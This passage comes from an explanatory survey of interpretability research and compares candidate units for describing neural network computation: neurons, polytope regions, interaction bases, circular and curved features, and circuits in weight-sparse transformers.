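4. Multiply the difference by the gradient, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness in the original model, and removing them almost completely destroyed its performance. The connections were less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

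They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They selected 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from 257 with high scores. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched groups that other researchers had found in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. The match suggests that an account of a computation can stay the same when the units change, though choosing neurons by their descriptions made a match more likely.

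Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) made a much broader claim for neurons. Neurons in recent models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at Goodfire, about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. The earlier project to label GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4, which Cammarata started, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 1.7% includes only neurons whose activity could be predicted from a description, while the 90% depends on what counts as a single job.

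Cammarata thinks most of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that whether this counts as one function or several is partly a matter of definition.

Cammarata also trained versions of an image model that differed in size by a factor of 300. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had neurons for particular kinds of car. If neurons are the units, each network therefore determines how finely its features are divided. A researcher still has to decide how to describe each neuron but, unlike with a dictionary, does not have to choose the number of units.

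In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised MLPs called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then identified which earlier components activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. The researchers still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

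The sparsity figures came from a single model and left out the shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a description of how the model processes one token could therefore become much longer as models grow.

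A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can also seem more coherent when judged by what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two contexts with little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented related concepts.

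None of this rules out superposition. The 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 14,336) all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, most of their output directions would have to overlap. The overlap would cause the same interference in later layers as any other overcomplete set of directions.

Using a fixed list of neurons as the units also does not determine a unique circuit. Yavuz describes an example from Cammarata's essay in which removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. But removing a different group of neurons might have had the same effect, as it did in the smaller models that Yavuz tested.

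### Regions and interactions

Two older proposals tried to define units by how the network computes instead of by which directions its activations occupy. Black, Sharkey and colleagues introduced the first, the polytope lens, in 2022 in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Within any region of inputs that switch on the same neurons, a ReLU network's output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. These regions have flat sides, so they are polytopes.

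The XOR network described earlier has two hidden neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), where *s* is the sum of the two inputs, and its output is the first minus twice the second. It has three regions:

| Region | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *s* below 0 | Neither | 0 |
| *s* between 0 and 1 | The first | *s* |
| *s* above 1 | Both | 2 − *s* |

A direction alone cannot describe this behaviour, because increasing *s* raises the output in one region and lowers it in the next. Black and colleagues reported that they could use polytopes to find regions with a single meaning in image classifiers and language models, even where directions had several meanings. They also found that polytope boundaries were denser where the meaning changed.

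The weights determine the regions uniquely, but there are too many regions to study individually. Fifty neurons can have up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) on-off patterns, so researchers have to group the regions, and the groups depend on how they measure similarity and where they set the cut-off. Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their neurons have no sharp boundary between on and off.

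The polytope lens did not become a standard method. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who co-authored the work, moved on to sparse autoencoders and later to parameter decomposition. RelP and attribution graphs use a related idea. They also treat the network as linear around one input, but they freeze more than the pattern of active neurons.

The local interaction basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a set of directions chosen to interact as little as possible between layers. The method uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each activation in one layer changes when an activation in the previous layer changes. It drops directions that do not affect later computation, then rotates the rest to line up with the singular vectors of the Jacobian. For example, if a layer triples its input along one direction and halves it along another at right angles, those two directions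 are the units. Principal component analysis instead picks the directions along which activations vary most, even if those directions have no effect on the next layer.

Such a basis is unique, up to reversing directions, when the layer stretches each direction by a different amount. It is not unique for the copied plane in the previous section, where any two perpendicular axes work. The basis also cannot have more elements than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot include all the features of a layer in superposition.

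Bushnaq and colleagues found that their method gave sparser interactions than principal component analysis in networks trained on modular addition or small images. In language models, they found no substantial improvement in sparsity or interpretability, and they concluded that the method in its current form was not applicable to large language models. Bushnaq then turned to parameter decomposition.

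### Circles and other curves

If a concept occupies a circle or a curve, the unit may have to be the whole shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues proposed a test for when a feature with several dimensions cannot be broken down further. Suppose we rotate its activations and split the coordinates into two parts, *a* and *b*. The feature is reducible if some rotation meets either of these conditions:

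- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The parts are never active together.

Points spread around a circle meet neither condition. Their coordinates are not independent, since the vertical one must be 0 if the horizontal one is 1. Both coordinates are also active at most points.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They tested whether larger models use the circles for questions such as "Two days from Monday is". When they changed only the activations in the circle's plane to represent another day, the models' answers tended to change to match.

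That shows the plane matters, but the plane could still hold seven one-dimensional features. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks arranged five unrelated features as a pentagon, and seven features could similarly form a heptagon. Neighbouring directions would be 51.4 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.62. A neuron could respond to Monday alone by taking the dot product with the Monday direction, subtracting 0.62 and applying a ReLU. Engels and colleagues' definition does not distinguish between the two accounts, because the heptagon's seven points are also irreducible.

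Calendar order alone does not show that features form a true circle. Unrelated features could go around a polygon in any order, but Prieto and colleagues showed in 2026 that order can come from the statistics of text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, they trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in passages. Words that often occur together ended up with similar directions, which produced cyclical structures like those in language models. The networks only had to recover the words, so a circle in the right order does not show that a model calculates with angles.

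Points between the days would provide better evidence. If a model placed Monday night between Monday and Tuesday, and later layers used its exact position, seven separate features would be a poor description. Engels and colleagues examined this in Mistral 7B and reported that its representation of weekdays was continuous. That supports describing weekdays as a circle in that model, but it does not establish how to interpret every circle found in activations.

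Character counts are a clearer example of a curved feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are already on the line, and it represents this count along a curve that twists through a space of about six dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the count with the line's width, which gives an estimate of how much room is left.

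Dictionary latents divide this curve into overlapping ranges of counts. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one representation. The computation is simpler to describe with the curve, because rotating it is one operation, whereas describing the same step with latents requires many separate connections.

The latents are also not unique. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has *n* evenly spaced directions, of which one can be active at a time. The average squared error is

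1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n).

The error is 0.032 with ten latents and 0.008 with 20, so doubling the dictionary cuts it by about three quarters, and no particular size is the right one. Rotating all ten directions by ten degrees gives a different dictionary with exactly the same error. Michaud and colleagues warned in 2025 that larger SAEs could use many of their latents on ever finer pieces of common curves and learn few new features.

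The plane that contains the circle does not depend on these choices, but real activations fit a plane less neatly, so researchers have to decide how many dimensions to include. They also need a way to find the curve. Engels and colleagues found their circles by first training a dictionary, and Gurnee and colleagues knew in advance that the task required counting.

### Networks trained to be sparse

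Researchers can also train a network so that its own parts are easier to use as units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each node of a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where the model reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

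Sparse weights remove some of the freedom to rotate the residual stream. If a neuron reads one coordinate with a weight of 1, rotating that coordinate and another by 45 degrees makes the neuron read both, with weights of 0.71. This turns one nonzero weight into two, so a strict limit on nonzero weights favors the original axes. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the researchers, calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to ensure that the connections contain no interference weights.

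Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task, replacing the activations outside it with their averages. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

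The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

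A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one, and keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Sparse models also still have some superposition. On harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be worth having even when the training method discourages it.

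Later work has looked at individual weights, which are even smaller units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. But one weight can still take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer divided its weights into more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes were no smaller and shared just as many parts.

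The 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* comes closest to testing uniqueness. It largely replicates Gao and colleagues' finding of smaller circuits, using models trained on simple stories. It then reports 100 runs of the circuit search on one model, varying the random starting point and the order of the data.

The task used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should match the gender of the first person named. The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender.

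Of the 100 runs, 77 found a circuit that was accurate enough on the original sentences. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero, which is what the second rule would produce. So circuits that passed the same test worked differently, even though a strict limit on the weights had fixed the units.

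Some of the accurate circuits may not reflect the model's own method. In the same post, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task that required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about ten nodes for the real pronoun task. In other circuits, nodes changed their role when the rest of the model was pruned. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

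These results are mainly evidence against the search method, not sparse training. The post replaced missing activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which gave larger but possibly more faithful circuits. Pruning also shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation step magnifies what remains, so a few nodes can appear to do what normally takes many. Freezing that step at its original values made the circuits larger. It also made them better at handling two names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.
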